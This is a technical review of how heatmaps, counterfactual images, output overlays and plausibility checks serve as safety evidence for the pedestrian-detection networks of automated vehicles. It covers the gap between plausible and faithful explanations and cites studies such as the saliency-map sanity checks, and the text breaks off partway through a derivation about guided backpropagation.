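# Visual inspection and plausibility checks as safety evidence for the perception models of automated vehicles

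## Why engineers want to look inside a perception model

An automated vehicle steers and brakes based on a description of its surroundings produced by a perception model. This model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose numerical settings (the parameters) come from training on examples. It takes in data from cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and outputs the objects, lanes and free road it detects. Nobody can tell from the parameters why the network reported a person in one image and an empty road in the next, which makes it hard to show that the vehicle is safe. One proposed remedy is to show the network's results, or the image regions it relied on, as pictures so that people can judge whether the network works for sensible reasons.

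The example here is a network that detects pedestrians in images from a forward-facing camera. For each image, it returns rectangles labeled "pedestrian", each with a score between 0 and 1. Other software drops the rectangles with low scores, links the rest from frame to frame, and passes them to a planner, which decides whether to brake. If the vehicle depends on this camera alone and the network returns no rectangle for a woman at the curb, the planner gets no input that would make it slow down for her.

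The robotaxi operator Waymo used to run separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights, but has since merged them into fewer, larger models, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Some developers go further and build an end-to-end driving model, which maps sensor data directly to steering or a planned path. Waymo instead keeps a perception component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data and outputs recognizable objects, as Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains, partly because engineers and programs can check a list of objects in ways they cannot check a steering command alone.

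### What code review and specification leave open

To train the pedestrian detector, engineers collect images x₁ to x_N and have annotators mark the correct rectangles y₁ to y_N. An optimization program then adjusts the parameters θ to make this quantity, the loss, as small as it can:

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer for image i. The formula has no terms for legs, faces or walking. Any pattern of pixels that raises this probability lowers the loss, whether the pattern belongs to the person or to the pavement behind her. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) also note in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* that these networks learn correlations between pixels and annotations without understanding meaning or cause.

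A reviewer learns little from reading a detector's source code. It consists of routines for multiplying and adding arrays of numbers, and the same routines with other parameters would detect dogs. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a literature review that also drew on workshops with Swedish automotive experts, concluded that source code review and exhaustive coverage testing (running every part of a program at least once) do not apply to deep neural networks. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reviewed the 75 software techniques in the car industry's main standard for malfunctioning electronics. Of these, 34 concern individual software units, and about 40% of the 34 do not apply to a trained model. The walk-through, in which colleagues step through a program together, would need adapting because a network is not transparent. Much of the standard still applies,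 mostly techniques that treat the component as a closed box.

The other traditional approach is to specify exactly what the component must do and then verify that it does so. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) offers the sample requirement that, when the vehicle is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector shall identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. This is clear enough about distance and position, but it doesn't define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Salay and colleagues doubted that anyone could, asking "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" People seem to understand such categories partly through examples, and rules capture them only in part. A training set takes the place of the missing specification, but it is bound to be incomplete, because a color image of one million pixels, with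 256 levels for each of three colors, can take 256^3,000,000 different forms, a number more than seven million digits long.

### Safety cases and functional insufficiencies

Without a full specification to verify against, developers have to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, a talk from the supplier Continental, describes the usual structure: a top claim, sub-claims under it, a strategy that connects them, and evidence at the bottom. The arguments may be deterministic, probabilistic or merely qualitative.

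*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for a pedestrian-recognition network in an emergency braking system. It splits the network's safety requirements into performance requirements and robustness requirements. The evidence for the sub-claim that these are the right requirements comes from a Fagan inspection, a formal review in which people examine a document for defects. Human inspection therefore already has a place in safety cases. But those reviewers could read what they were judging, and someone who looks at a picture of a network's behavior may not be able to.

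Every safety case is tied to an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the developers intend the vehicle to drive itself. A safety case for a highway system, for example, does not cover mountain roads. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) points out that people describe the domain in words such as "rain" or "intersection", but the network receives pixels, and no description in words can specify every pixel pattern that rain at an intersection might produce.

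An automated vehicle can cause harm within its intended domain even when everything works as built, because the system may have a limitation called a functional insufficiency. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) is the standard for such limitations. A limitation can have no effect for a long time, until a triggering condition causes the network to produce a wrong output, which the vehicle may act on.

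Reflective clothing seems to be one such trigger. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reported in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that clothes that make people stand out to human drivers may hide them from automatic brakes. Researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards a crossing dummy, without road lighting and at two levels of illumination, and two of the cars hit it on most runs, according to Safety+Health's *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi-vis clothing, IIHS says*. Because the researchers tested complete braking systems, the results do not show whether a camera network, a radar or the braking logic was at fault, which an engineer fixing the problem would want to know.

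Other triggers come from the training data. *PCICF* (2025) cites an example from the ISO standard in which detection algorithms ignore a skateboarder because the skateboard moves faster than the walking pedestrians in the training data.

### Three kinds of plausibility check

A plausibility check tests whether a model's output, or the apparent reason for it, agrees with what people know about the world. The term covers three activities that produce quite different evidence.

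In heatmap inspection, a program computes an overlay marking the image regions that supposedly influenced one detection, and a person judges from those regions whether the network's apparent reason for the detection makes sense. Gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) is a well-known way to compute the overlay. Schwalbe lists heatmap methods "for plausibility checks" among the techniques for verifying a network before it goes on the road.

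Output inspection is simpler. The engineer plays back a drive with the network's rectangles drawn over the video and looks for people the network missed or objects, such as mailboxes, that it mistook for people. When the image is clear, she can see for herself whether somebody is standing there. But she can't see why the network drew a rectangle, because a correct one looks the same whether the network found the person or guessed from the surroundings. Heatmap inspection and output inspection are the two forms of visual inspection, in which a person judges a picture.

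A rule check needs no human viewer, because a program compares the model's outputs with constraints written beforehand. Willers and colleagues give the example that a pedestrian will probably not disappear within a few milliseconds, and Salay and colleagues suggest discarding any detected "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall. A program that runs such checks while the vehicle drives is called a runtime monitor. Waymo describes a related system, a separate onboard layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law and blocks those that fail. Rule checks can cover every frame of every drive, but they catch only violations that somebody foresaw. For example, a rule about disappearing pedestrians will miss a pedestrian whom the network never detects.

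### Plausible and faithful explanations

In heatmap inspection, unlike in the other two checks, the viewer cannot see what she is supposed to judge. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which correctly show what the model used. They wrote about language models, but the distinction applies equally to images.

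Suppose that nearly everyone on the roadway in the collected images is on a crosswalk. The white stripes then predict a pedestrian quite well, and the detector comes to depend on them. The stripes are a shortcut, a cue that gives the right answer in the collected data but has no reliable connection with it on the road. An engineer looks at a heatmap of one detection and is satisfied because the bright patch covers the pedestrian's head and torso. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because it doesn't show that the detector depends on the stripes. The vehicle may then fail to detect people who step out between parked cars, where there is no crosswalk.

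If the model relied on the stripes to detect the person, a heatmap that highlighted the stripes would look implausible but be accurate, and it would be far more useful to the engineer than one that highlighted the person. To find out whether the model relies on the stripes or the person, she has to alter the image. She can paint out the stripes and see whether the bounding box disappears, or paint out the person and see whether it stays.

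Networks do learn such dependencies. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, studied a network that labels every pixel of a scene, and found that it often used the presence of cars to tell road from sidewalk. Its overlap score for sidewalks, the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, was 0.67 on photographs with cars and 0.40 on photographs without. Streets without cars may differ in other ways too, so edited images give stronger evidence. Erasing a car noticeably changed the score for sidewalks in 22% of cases and for roads in 21%. Shetty et al. called this dependence potentially catastrophic for self-driving cars.

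Newer detectors also rely on background. For *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) moved objects from everyday photographs onto other natural backgrounds and ran five detectors on the results. The number of missed objects rose by between 90% and 227%, while false detections fell. Cutting and pasting can leave traces that themselves confuse a network, but the team reports the same tendency in unedited photographs. The study used 30 general kinds of object and detectors with no special training for driving, so its figures do not apply to a production vehicle. Its method of exposing the dependence by changing images and counting errors, which Shetty's team also used, does carry over.

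Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even a careful viewer cannot judge whether a heatmap is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not have needed it. Showing that people work better with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights bear no relation to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against demanding perfect faithfulness. Every explanation simplifies, so a search for counterexamples will always succeed, and the practical question is whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language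 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

An explanation can be both plausible and faithful. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) compared heatmaps for two object detectors with attention maps from people who did the same task and knew nothing about how the models worked. In most cases the human maps scored higher on faithfulness. This reflects poorly on the heatmap methods but is mildly encouraging about the detectors, which may use much the same parts of an image as people do. However, an average over ordinary images gives little reassurance about rare scenes in which the detectors and people use different parts of the image.

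### How Bosch engineers framed the problem

Willers and colleagues, who worked on automated driving at the supplier Bosch, listed nine safety concerns about neural networks in perception, the third of which is "incomprehensible behavior." They note that safety engineers like to trace a failure back through its causes, for instance with a fault tree, but can hardly establish a causal link between a network's input and its prediction. People also look for weaknesses in terms of lighting, position and behavior, while the network's weaknesses lie in patterns of pixel values that may not correspond to anything a person would think of.

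The Bosch engineers propose one remedy for this concern, which they call "gray-box" methods. These are heatmaps such as Grad-CAM, or networks that must also output something interpretable, such as an object's attributes. The engineers say these methods cannot enable an analytical safety evaluation, meaning one that derives safety from the workings of the network. But the methods can make a test result more informative, and they may help estimate how uncertain a prediction is, for example by comparing the regions that decided it with where such regions usually fall for that class of object. Even for these uses, someone must first show that the method itself is trustworthy, which the engineers call a non-trivial task.

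Four years later Abrecht and colleagues, also at Bosch, expanded the nine concerns to fourteen and kept incomprehensibility unchanged. They write that it reduces evaluation to "mostly statistical tests of a black box", in which engineers feed the network many images, count the errors, and infer a failure rate. They add that two networks can perform equally well by the measure used in training and still have completely different hidden weaknesses, which is a reason not to rely on error counts alone. For example, one pedestrian detector might respond to the people themselves and another to crosswalks, and a test set full of crosswalks would not reveal the difference.

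Engineers want to look inside a perception model because a faithful picture would show whether it relies on the pedestrian or on a shortcut. But the available explanation methods can be unfaithful. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to rely on known shortcuts and found that explanations did little to reveal a shortcut the user did not already suspect. Heatmap-type methods also sometimes pointed to a shortcut that the model did not use. Before putting a heatmap of a pedestrian detector into a safety case, an engineer therefore needs to know what a reassuring or disturbing heatmap proves.

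## How the pictures are made

What a heatmap proves depends on how it was calculated. Two programs can highlight the same pedestrian for different reasons. One estimates how the detector's score would respond to a slight change in those pixels, while the other covers the pixels and measures how the score changes. An engineer who suspects that her detector relies on crosswalk stripes has to know which calculation produced the heatmap.

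### Input gradients

The simplest heatmap colors each pixel by the size of a derivative. The detector's "pedestrian" score y for one rectangle is a function of all the pixel values in the image. If xᵢ is the value of pixel i, the derivative ∂y/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel gets slightly brighter and all other pixels stay the same. Backpropagation, which is also used to adjust the network's parameters during training, computes these derivatives for all pixels in one backward pass through the network.

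The map shows which pixels the score is most sensitive to, and these needn't be the pixels that produced the score. Suppose x₁ measures how clearly a head is visible, x₂ measures how clearly legs are visible, and the score is min(1, x₁ + x₂). If x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the score is 1, and a slight change to either doesn't affect it. Both derivatives are zero, so the map is blank on the head and legs, although covering both would reduce the score to zero.

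Gradient maps are also hard to read. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) point out in *Grad-CAM* that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, two refined versions of the method produce nearly the same picture for "cat" as for "dog". Mastroianni and Sager-Müller (2024), in *Validation of ML Models from the Field of XAI for Computer Vision*, compared four heatmap methods on a street scene in which a network labeled cars and people pixel by pixel. The gradient map had hardly any strong marks on the cars or the people, and the researchers dropped the method because its picture was so hard to interpret. This was a judgment about the map's plausibility, so it doesn't show whether the map was faithful to the network.

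### Grad-CAM

Many perception models are convolutional networks. Each layer slides small filters over the output of the layer before it, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Filters in early layers respond to edges, and those in late layers respond to larger patterns such as parts of objects. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are complex but the feature maps still preserve their positions.

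The program first calculates how much each feature map matters to the score yᶜ for class c. It takes the derivative of the score with respect to every cell (i, j) of feature map Aᵏ and averages over the Z cells:

αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and replaces negative totals with zero, an operation known as ReLU:

Lᶜ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ)

Finally, it stretches this grid to the size of the image and lays it on top. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 by 14 cells. On a camera image 1,920 pixels wide, each cell would be 137 pixels wide, wider than a distant pedestrian.

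Suppose a layer has only two feature maps, each of 2 by 2 cells. The first responds to legs and has a 4 at top left, the second responds to painted stripes and has a 2 at bottom right, and all other cells are 0. If the maps have weights of 0.5 and 1, the top left corner scores 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the bottom right corner scores 1 × 2 = 2. The two corners are equally bright in the picture, which gives the engineer a reason to worry about the stripes.

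If the second weight is −1 instead, stripes lower the pedestrian score. The bottom right corner comes to −2, and ReLU turns this into 0. The heatmap then shows a single bright patch on the legs, just as it would if the stripes had no effect on the score. This matters because evidence against the class makes a detector miss people. If a bicycle wheel lowers the "pedestrian" score of a man pushing his bicycle, an ordinary Grad-CAM map will leave the wheel dark.

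Selvaraju and colleagues included ReLU to keep only features that favor the class, and because the maps sometimes spread to other objects without it. They also show the features that count against the class by reversing the sign of the gradients. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 1, and the map highlights the stripes, with a score of 2, instead of the legs. This second map marks features that the first leaves out, whose removal would make the network more confident in the class.

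A bright patch in the right place doesn't show that the network detected the object. Selvaraju et al. altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, too slightly for people to notice, so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" one of about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still marked the cat. They reasonably present this as robustness, but it also means that a network can produce a sensible-looking map for "pedestrian" while giving almost no probability to a pedestrian being there, so the score has to appear next to the map.

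A heatmap shows which part of an image a network relied on, but not what about that part mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and its heatmaps highlighted faces and hair. The researchers suspected that the network was using gender. They counted the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the images, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%. Heatmap inspection succeeded here, but people had to infer that gender was the cue, and the count and retraining supported that inference. Such inferences may be harder to make for road scenes. Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2022) observe in *OCTET* that a bright patch on a traffic light does not reveal whether the color mattered, and one on a pedestrian does not reveal whether the direction she was facing mattered.

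### VisualBackProp

Engineers at NVIDIA and their academic partners developed a different method for networks that steer a car directly from camera images. *VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) uses no gradients. It averages all the feature maps in each layer into one map. Starting with the deepest layer, it enlarges the map to the size of the one before it, multiplies the two cell by cell, and repeats this with the product until it reaches the input image. A pixel stays bright only if the network was active at that place in every layer. The shallow layers add sharp outlines to the regions that the deep layers mark as relevant.

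The team trained steering networks on 190,000 road images labeled only with the steering wheel angle. The resulting masks mostly covered lane markings and left out horizontal lines on the road, which are irrelevant to steering. When the left marking disappeared between frames, the mask moved to the right marking. In a sharp turn where the predicted angle was about 21 degrees off, the mask covered a poor cue, which a developer would want to see when debugging.

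As evidence about the steering decision, however, the mask is weaker than it looks. Bojarski and colleagues prove that the brightness of pixel X is

φ(X) = c · γ(X) · Σ_P Π_e a_e

where γ(X) is the pixel's value, c is a constant, and the sum runs over all paths P from the pixel to the last convolutional layer. Along each path the program multiplies the activations a_e, meaning the outputs of the neurons on it. The pixel's actual contribution, by the team's own definition, also includes the connection weights w_e, which determine whether one neuron excites or inhibits the next. The team argues that the difference is small when the filters are small, and leaves a closer study of it to future work.

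A second gap is that the calculation begins at the last convolutional layer, although in these networks three more layers turn that layer's output into a steering angle. Replacing those three layers with others that steer the opposite way would leave the mask unchanged. The mask therefore shows which parts of the image activated the convolutional layers, but not which parts determined the angle.

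Because the method needs only convolutional layers, other developers have applied it widely. *Multimodal End-to-End Learning for Autonomous Steering in Adverse Road and Weather Conditions* (2020) presents separate masks for the camera and lidar branches of one steering network. The lidar branch responded to the right lane line, the road shoulders and some objects beyond the road. In *Deep Steering* (2017), a variant of the method highlighted lane markings, nearby vehicles and, in one scene, the silhouette of a valley. The silhouette might help to predict where the road bends, or it might be a shortcut learned from a few roads in the dataset, and the mask would look the same in either case.

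### Masking parts of the image

Masking methods cover part of the image, run the network again and record how the output changes, instead of calculating anything inside the network. *RISE* (2018) does this for networks that assign one label to a whole image. It darkens random combinations of regions, records the label's score for each masked image, and adds up the masks, weighted by their scores. A pixel is bright in the resulting picture if the score tended to be high when that pixel was visible.

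Object detectors complicate matters because they return many rectangles, which shift or disappear when the image changes. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, extended the method to detectors and named it D-RISE. The user picks a target detection d_t. For each masked image, the program compares the target with every rectangle d_j that the detector now proposes, using this similarity score:

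s(d_t, d_j) = IoU(L_t, L_j) · (P_t · P_j)/(‖P_t‖ ‖P_j‖) · O_j

The first factor, intersection over union, measures how much the two rectangles overlap. The second is the cosine similarity of their class probabilities, which is 1 if the probabilities are in the same proportions. The third, objectness, is the detector's estimate of how likely the new rectangle is to contain any object, and the program omits it for detectors that don't calculate one. If the overlap is 0.8, the class similarity 0.9 and the objectness 0.5, the score is 0.36. If the overlap falls to 0.1 with the other factors unchanged, the score drops to 0.045, even though the detector still reports a pedestrian. The highest score among all proposals becomes the weight of that mask.

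Petsiuk and colleagues typically used 5,000 masks, each made from a 16-by-16 grid in which every cell had a 50% chance of staying visible. Their maps showed that detectors relied on things outside the bounding box, such as ski poles when detecting skis and a tap when detecting a sink. An engineer would check whether pedestrian detection depends on crosswalks in the same way.

D-RISE can also explain a missed detection. The target doesn't have to come from the detector, so the engineer can draw a rectangle around the woman at the curb and ask which parts of the image bring the detector closest to reporting her. Petsiuk and colleagues note that gradient methods cannot do this, because a missing detection gives them no output to start from. This may be the most valuable property of any method here for safety work, since missed people are the main concern.

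One weakness of the method is that a detector may behave oddly on street images with half their squares blacked out, since no camera produces such images. Adapting the score can also change what the map explains. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) modified the score for the default version of the YOLOv8 detector so that it focuses on position and objectness. The resulting map explains less about why the detector called something a pedestrian rather than a cyclist.

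### Attention weights

Many newer perception models are transformers, which have a built-in quantity that resembles a heatmap. In a typical transformer detector, the program divides the image features into patches and keeps a set of object queries, each a list of numbers that comes to describe one possible object. For each query q, the network compares q with a key kᵢ calculated from every patch and converts the results into attention weights:

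aᵢ = softmax(q · kᵢ/√d)

Here d is the length of the lists, and softmax turns any set of numbers into positive ones that add up to 1. For example, comparison results of 2, 1 and 0 for three patches become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then multiplies another set of numbers from the patches, called the values, by these weights and adds up the results. Drawing the weights over the image takes almost no extra computation, because the network has already calculated them.

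The weights describe how the network mixes information, which is only part of how it reaches an output. If the value from the first patch is close to zero, the patch adds almost nothing despite its weight of 0.67. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, object to raw attention maps on such grounds. They also criticize attention rollout, which multiplies the weights through successive layers, because it cannot separate evidence for an output from evidence against it. Their method multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, drops negative products, averages over the parallel attention calculations in a layer, and accumulates the result from layer to layer. For a detector, this yields one heatmap per detected object. Dropping the negative products hides evidence against the class, as in Grad-CAM.

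Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps*, studied a detector that takes images from six cameras and outputs three-dimensional boxes. Each of its six decoder layers attended to a different part of a pedestrian, and attention tended to fall on the lower torso and legs. A map from the last layer alone, the usual choice, would therefore wrongly suggest that the detector used only one part of the body. The team combined the layers by taking the average or the maximum. In its masking tests, maps from raw attention did better than gradient-based ones, whereas Chefer and colleagues had found their gradient-based method better. The models differ in design, so the ranking probably depends on the architecture.

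Beemelmanns and colleagues leave out queries whose class probabilities all fall below a threshold, since those count as background. A pedestrian the detector missed therefore gets no attention map unless the engineer looks for the query that should have detected her.

### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual explanation is a new image in place of an overlay. It shows the smallest meaningful change to a scene that would alter the model's output, so it can reveal what mattered as well as where. OCTET, which Zemni and colleagues developed largely at the supplier Valeo's research laboratory, produces such images for networks that judge whether a car can go forward, stop, or turn left or right. It relies on a generator G, a separate network that turns a code z into a picture. Given a decision model M, the original scene's code z_q and the opposite decision y, the program looks for

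argmin_z L_decision(M(G(z)), y) + λ · L_dist(z, z_q)

The first term is small when the model makes the opposite decision, the second is small when the scene has barely changed, and λ sets the balance between them. The code describes the scene as 40 ellipses, each with a position, size, shape, rotation and style, so the program can move a car without redrawing the street. *STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues) had earlier produced counterfactual driving scenes, but it kept every object in place, so it could not test whether position mattered. In one OCTET example, the model decided that the car could go left, and the program reversed this decision by moving the cars parked on the left closer.

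The definition of the search must include the word "meaningful". *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) shows that counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent to adversarial examples, which are images altered just enough to fool a network, often invisibly. The paper attributes the difference to semantics, meaning whether the change corresponds to something people can interpret. OCTET avoids invisible changes because its generator produces only images that resemble ordinary driving scenes. This makes the result easy to interpret, but it also biases the search toward human categories. If a detector depends on a texture that people cannot see, the program is likely to find and present some other change.

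The generator also introduces errors. The program has to reproduce the original photograph before making any deliberate changes, and Zemni and colleagues report that the model's decision stayed the same after this step in 91.3% of cases, so reproduction alone changed the decision for roughly one image in eleven.

*SAFE* (2023) uses a heatmap to decide where to change the image. In one scene its program faded out the vehicle ahead, and the driving model's decision changed from "Stop" to "Go". In another it faded out a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle and turned a street sign into a green traffic light. The paper concludes that the model had learned to focus on relevant features. The first scene supports this reasonably well, but the second doesn't show which of the three changes the model responded to, and the green light alone might have been enough. Because a heatmap guided the changes, a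 shortcut that the heatmap missed would probably not have shown up in the pictures.

*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej, 2024) deals with scattered changes by letting the user mark one region and keeping the rest of the image fixed. They developed this method for image classifiers. If it were applied to a pedestrian detector, an engineer could mark the crosswalk and check whether any realistic change there makes the rectangle around the person disappear.

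### Computing cost and multi-camera models

The published times come from different networks and computers, so only large differences mean much.

| Technique | Reported time | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| VisualBackProp | 2.0 milliseconds | Steering network, laptop graphics chip (Bojarski and colleagues) |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the layers in shares | 24.6 milliseconds | Same |
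| Grad-CAM | 4 seconds | Street-scene segmentation (Mastroianni and Sager-Müller) |
| Input gradients | 18 seconds | Same |
| Feature ablation, which replaces chosen regions | 117 seconds | Same |
| LIME, which removes regions repeatedly and fits a simple model to the results | 144 seconds | Same |
| D-RISE, 5,000 masks | 70 or 170 seconds | YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN detector, data-center chip (Petsiuk and colleagues) |
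| OCTET | 28 seconds, after 17 days of training the generator | Driving-decision network (Zemni and colleagues) |

Half an hour of driving recorded at ten images per second produces 18,000 images. At the reported speeds, VisualBackProp would process them in 36 seconds and D-RISE would need about 15 days on one chip. Engineers can therefore watch VisualBackProp masks during a drive, but they have to choose a small number of scenes for D-RISE, and that choice affects what they find.

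Transformers rule out some of the fast methods. VisualBackProp needs a stack of convolutional layers, so in a mixed model it covers at most the convolutional part. Grad-CAM still works if the program multiplies attention weights by their gradients, but this takes a lot of memory and time, according to Beemelmanns and colleagues. Attention maps are the most practical method for multi-camera transformers, since one query draws on all six images at once and the map can show an object that straddles two of them. D-RISE works with any architecture because it needs only inputs and outputs. But six images with a 16-by-16 grid each have 1,536 cells to test, compared with 256 for a single image, and Petsiuk and colleagues found that finer grids need more masks for a good map.

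### Boxes, segmentation overlays and occupancy grids

A picture of a model's output shows only what the model predicted, so the viewer doesn't have to ask whether it faithfully represents the model's reasons. Making the picture still involves choices. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) describes two common detector designs. One-stage detectors usually divide the image into a grid and predict a class and a rectangle for each cell. Two-stage detectors first propose regions and then classify them, which is slower but more accurate. Both designs produce far more rectangles than the viewer sees, because software removes duplicates and rectangles with low scores before drawing the rest. If the cutoff is 0.5, a pedestrian with a score of 0.45 gets no rectangle and looks the same as one the network missed entirely.

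A segmentation overlay colors every pixel by class, so the viewer can see the edge of the road or a leg sticking out from behind a van. An overlay can be easy to read and still be inaccurate. Mastroianni and Sager-Müller tested a general-purpose network on 122 street images from Zurich, and its average overlap with the true regions was 0.63 for cars and only 0.23 for people.

An occupancy grid divides the space around the vehicle into cells and assigns each cell a probability of being occupied. It can represent objects for which the model has no class, such as a fallen ladder. However, it shows the viewer less detail, so a block of occupied cells may be a child or a trash can.

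### Readable scenes and the planner

In *Visual Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving Using Semantic Segmentation*, Hofmarcher, Unterthiner and colleagues (2019) proposed making such a picture part of the driving system. They argue for a tiered design over end-to-end driving. In this design, one network assigns a class to every pixel, and an interpretable driving system takes the result as its input. They reason that a system must show how it has classified what is in front of it before it can explain a decision. They designed a segmentation network that runs in real time on the limited computers in production vehicles.

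This design has the advantage that the engineer and the planner work from the same picture, so if the segmentation labels a pedestrian as road, the engineer can see the error that the planner will act on. But the picture doesn't show why the network chose those labels. The network that Shetty's team found to be relying on cars to tell road from sidewalk was a segmentation network with readable output. The design also discards whatever the classes leave out, such as whether a pedestrian is looking at her phone, which a planner could use.

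End-to-end models keep that information but don't have to output any objects. Developers can attach a decoder, which is a set of extra layers that turns the model's internal features into boxes, lanes or an occupancy grid that people can look at. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, a review by Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), lists interpretable design and auxiliary explanations as separate categories. Hofmarcher's proposal fits the first category, and an attached decoder is closer to the second.

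In an end-to-end model with a decoder, the network calculates features h from the sensor data, the planning layers calculate a path P(h), and the decoder draws a scene D(h). In the tiered design, the path is P(D(h)), so the planner receives only the scene. In the end-to-end model, the path may depend on parts of h that the decoder ignores, and the decoder may use parts that have no effect on the path. The screen could then show a pedestrian in the road while the planned path runs through her. Training the planning layers and decoder together makes them more likely to share information, but does not guarantee it.

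To test the connection between the decoded scene and the path, an engineer can alter h until the pedestrian disappears from the scene, then check whether the path changes. If the path stays the same, the picture of the pedestrian was not evidence that the vehicle would brake for her.

The same question applies to systems designed to keep readable outputs, such as Waymo's, which produces a list of objects. If the planner receives only that list, a pedestrian missing from it cannot influence the path, so an inspector who spots the omission has found a real hazard. If the planner also receives features that nobody can read, the vehicle might brake for a pedestrian who is not on the list, or fail to brake for one who is.

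## Proofs and laboratory tests of heatmaps

A heatmap is evidence of what a pedestrian detector has learned only if a detector that had learned something else would have produced a different heatmap. Researchers have examined this condition mathematically and in experiments. Most of them used networks that assign one label to a whole photograph, because what such a network learns is easier to control.

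### Randomizing parameters and labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a network's heatmaps depend on what it has learned. They calculated a heatmap for a trained network, replaced the network's parameters with random numbers, and calculated the heatmap again for the same image. In one version they randomized only one layer at a time. In another they started at the output and worked back toward the input until no learned parameters were left, which took 17 steps for the image classifier Inception v3. A network with random parameters cannot recognize anything, so the second heatmap should look very different from the first.

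In another test, the team shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until its predictions matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network could do this only by memorizing, and on new images it did no better than guessing. The team then compared this network's heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. This variant of the gradient method sets negative gradients to zero at each layer during the backward pass, which gives much cleaner pictures. Its heatmaps stayed the same however much of the network the team randomized, and they still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence when the network had been trained on shuffled labels. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to sharpen it, also failed.

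The result for integrated gradients depended on how the team drew the map. The method adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. When the map distinguished positive from negative values, its correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the team randomized the top layers. When it showed only the size of the values, the shape of a bird remained visible after several steps, because the multiplication carries shapes from the photograph into the map. An inspector could therefore see a convincing bird in the heatmap of a network that can no longer recognize birds.

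Adebayo's team also ran an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps. An inspector hopes to see bright pixels along a pedestrian's outline, so she may mistake a drawing of edges for an explanation of the network's output.

### Why some heatmaps redraw the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why guided backpropagation behaves this way. Their simplest case is a network with one convolutional layer, whose filters w₁ to w_N are random. A filter responds to an image patch y only if wᵢ · y is positive, and the network multiplies each response by a random weight vᵢ and adds up the results. For this patch, the ordinary gradient is

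Σ vᵢ wᵢ, summed over the filters with wᵢ · y > 0

The weights vᵢ are negative as often as positive, so the terms largely cancel and the map looks like noise. Guided backpropagation replaces the negative weights with zero:

Σ max(vᵢ, 0) wᵢ, summed over the same filters

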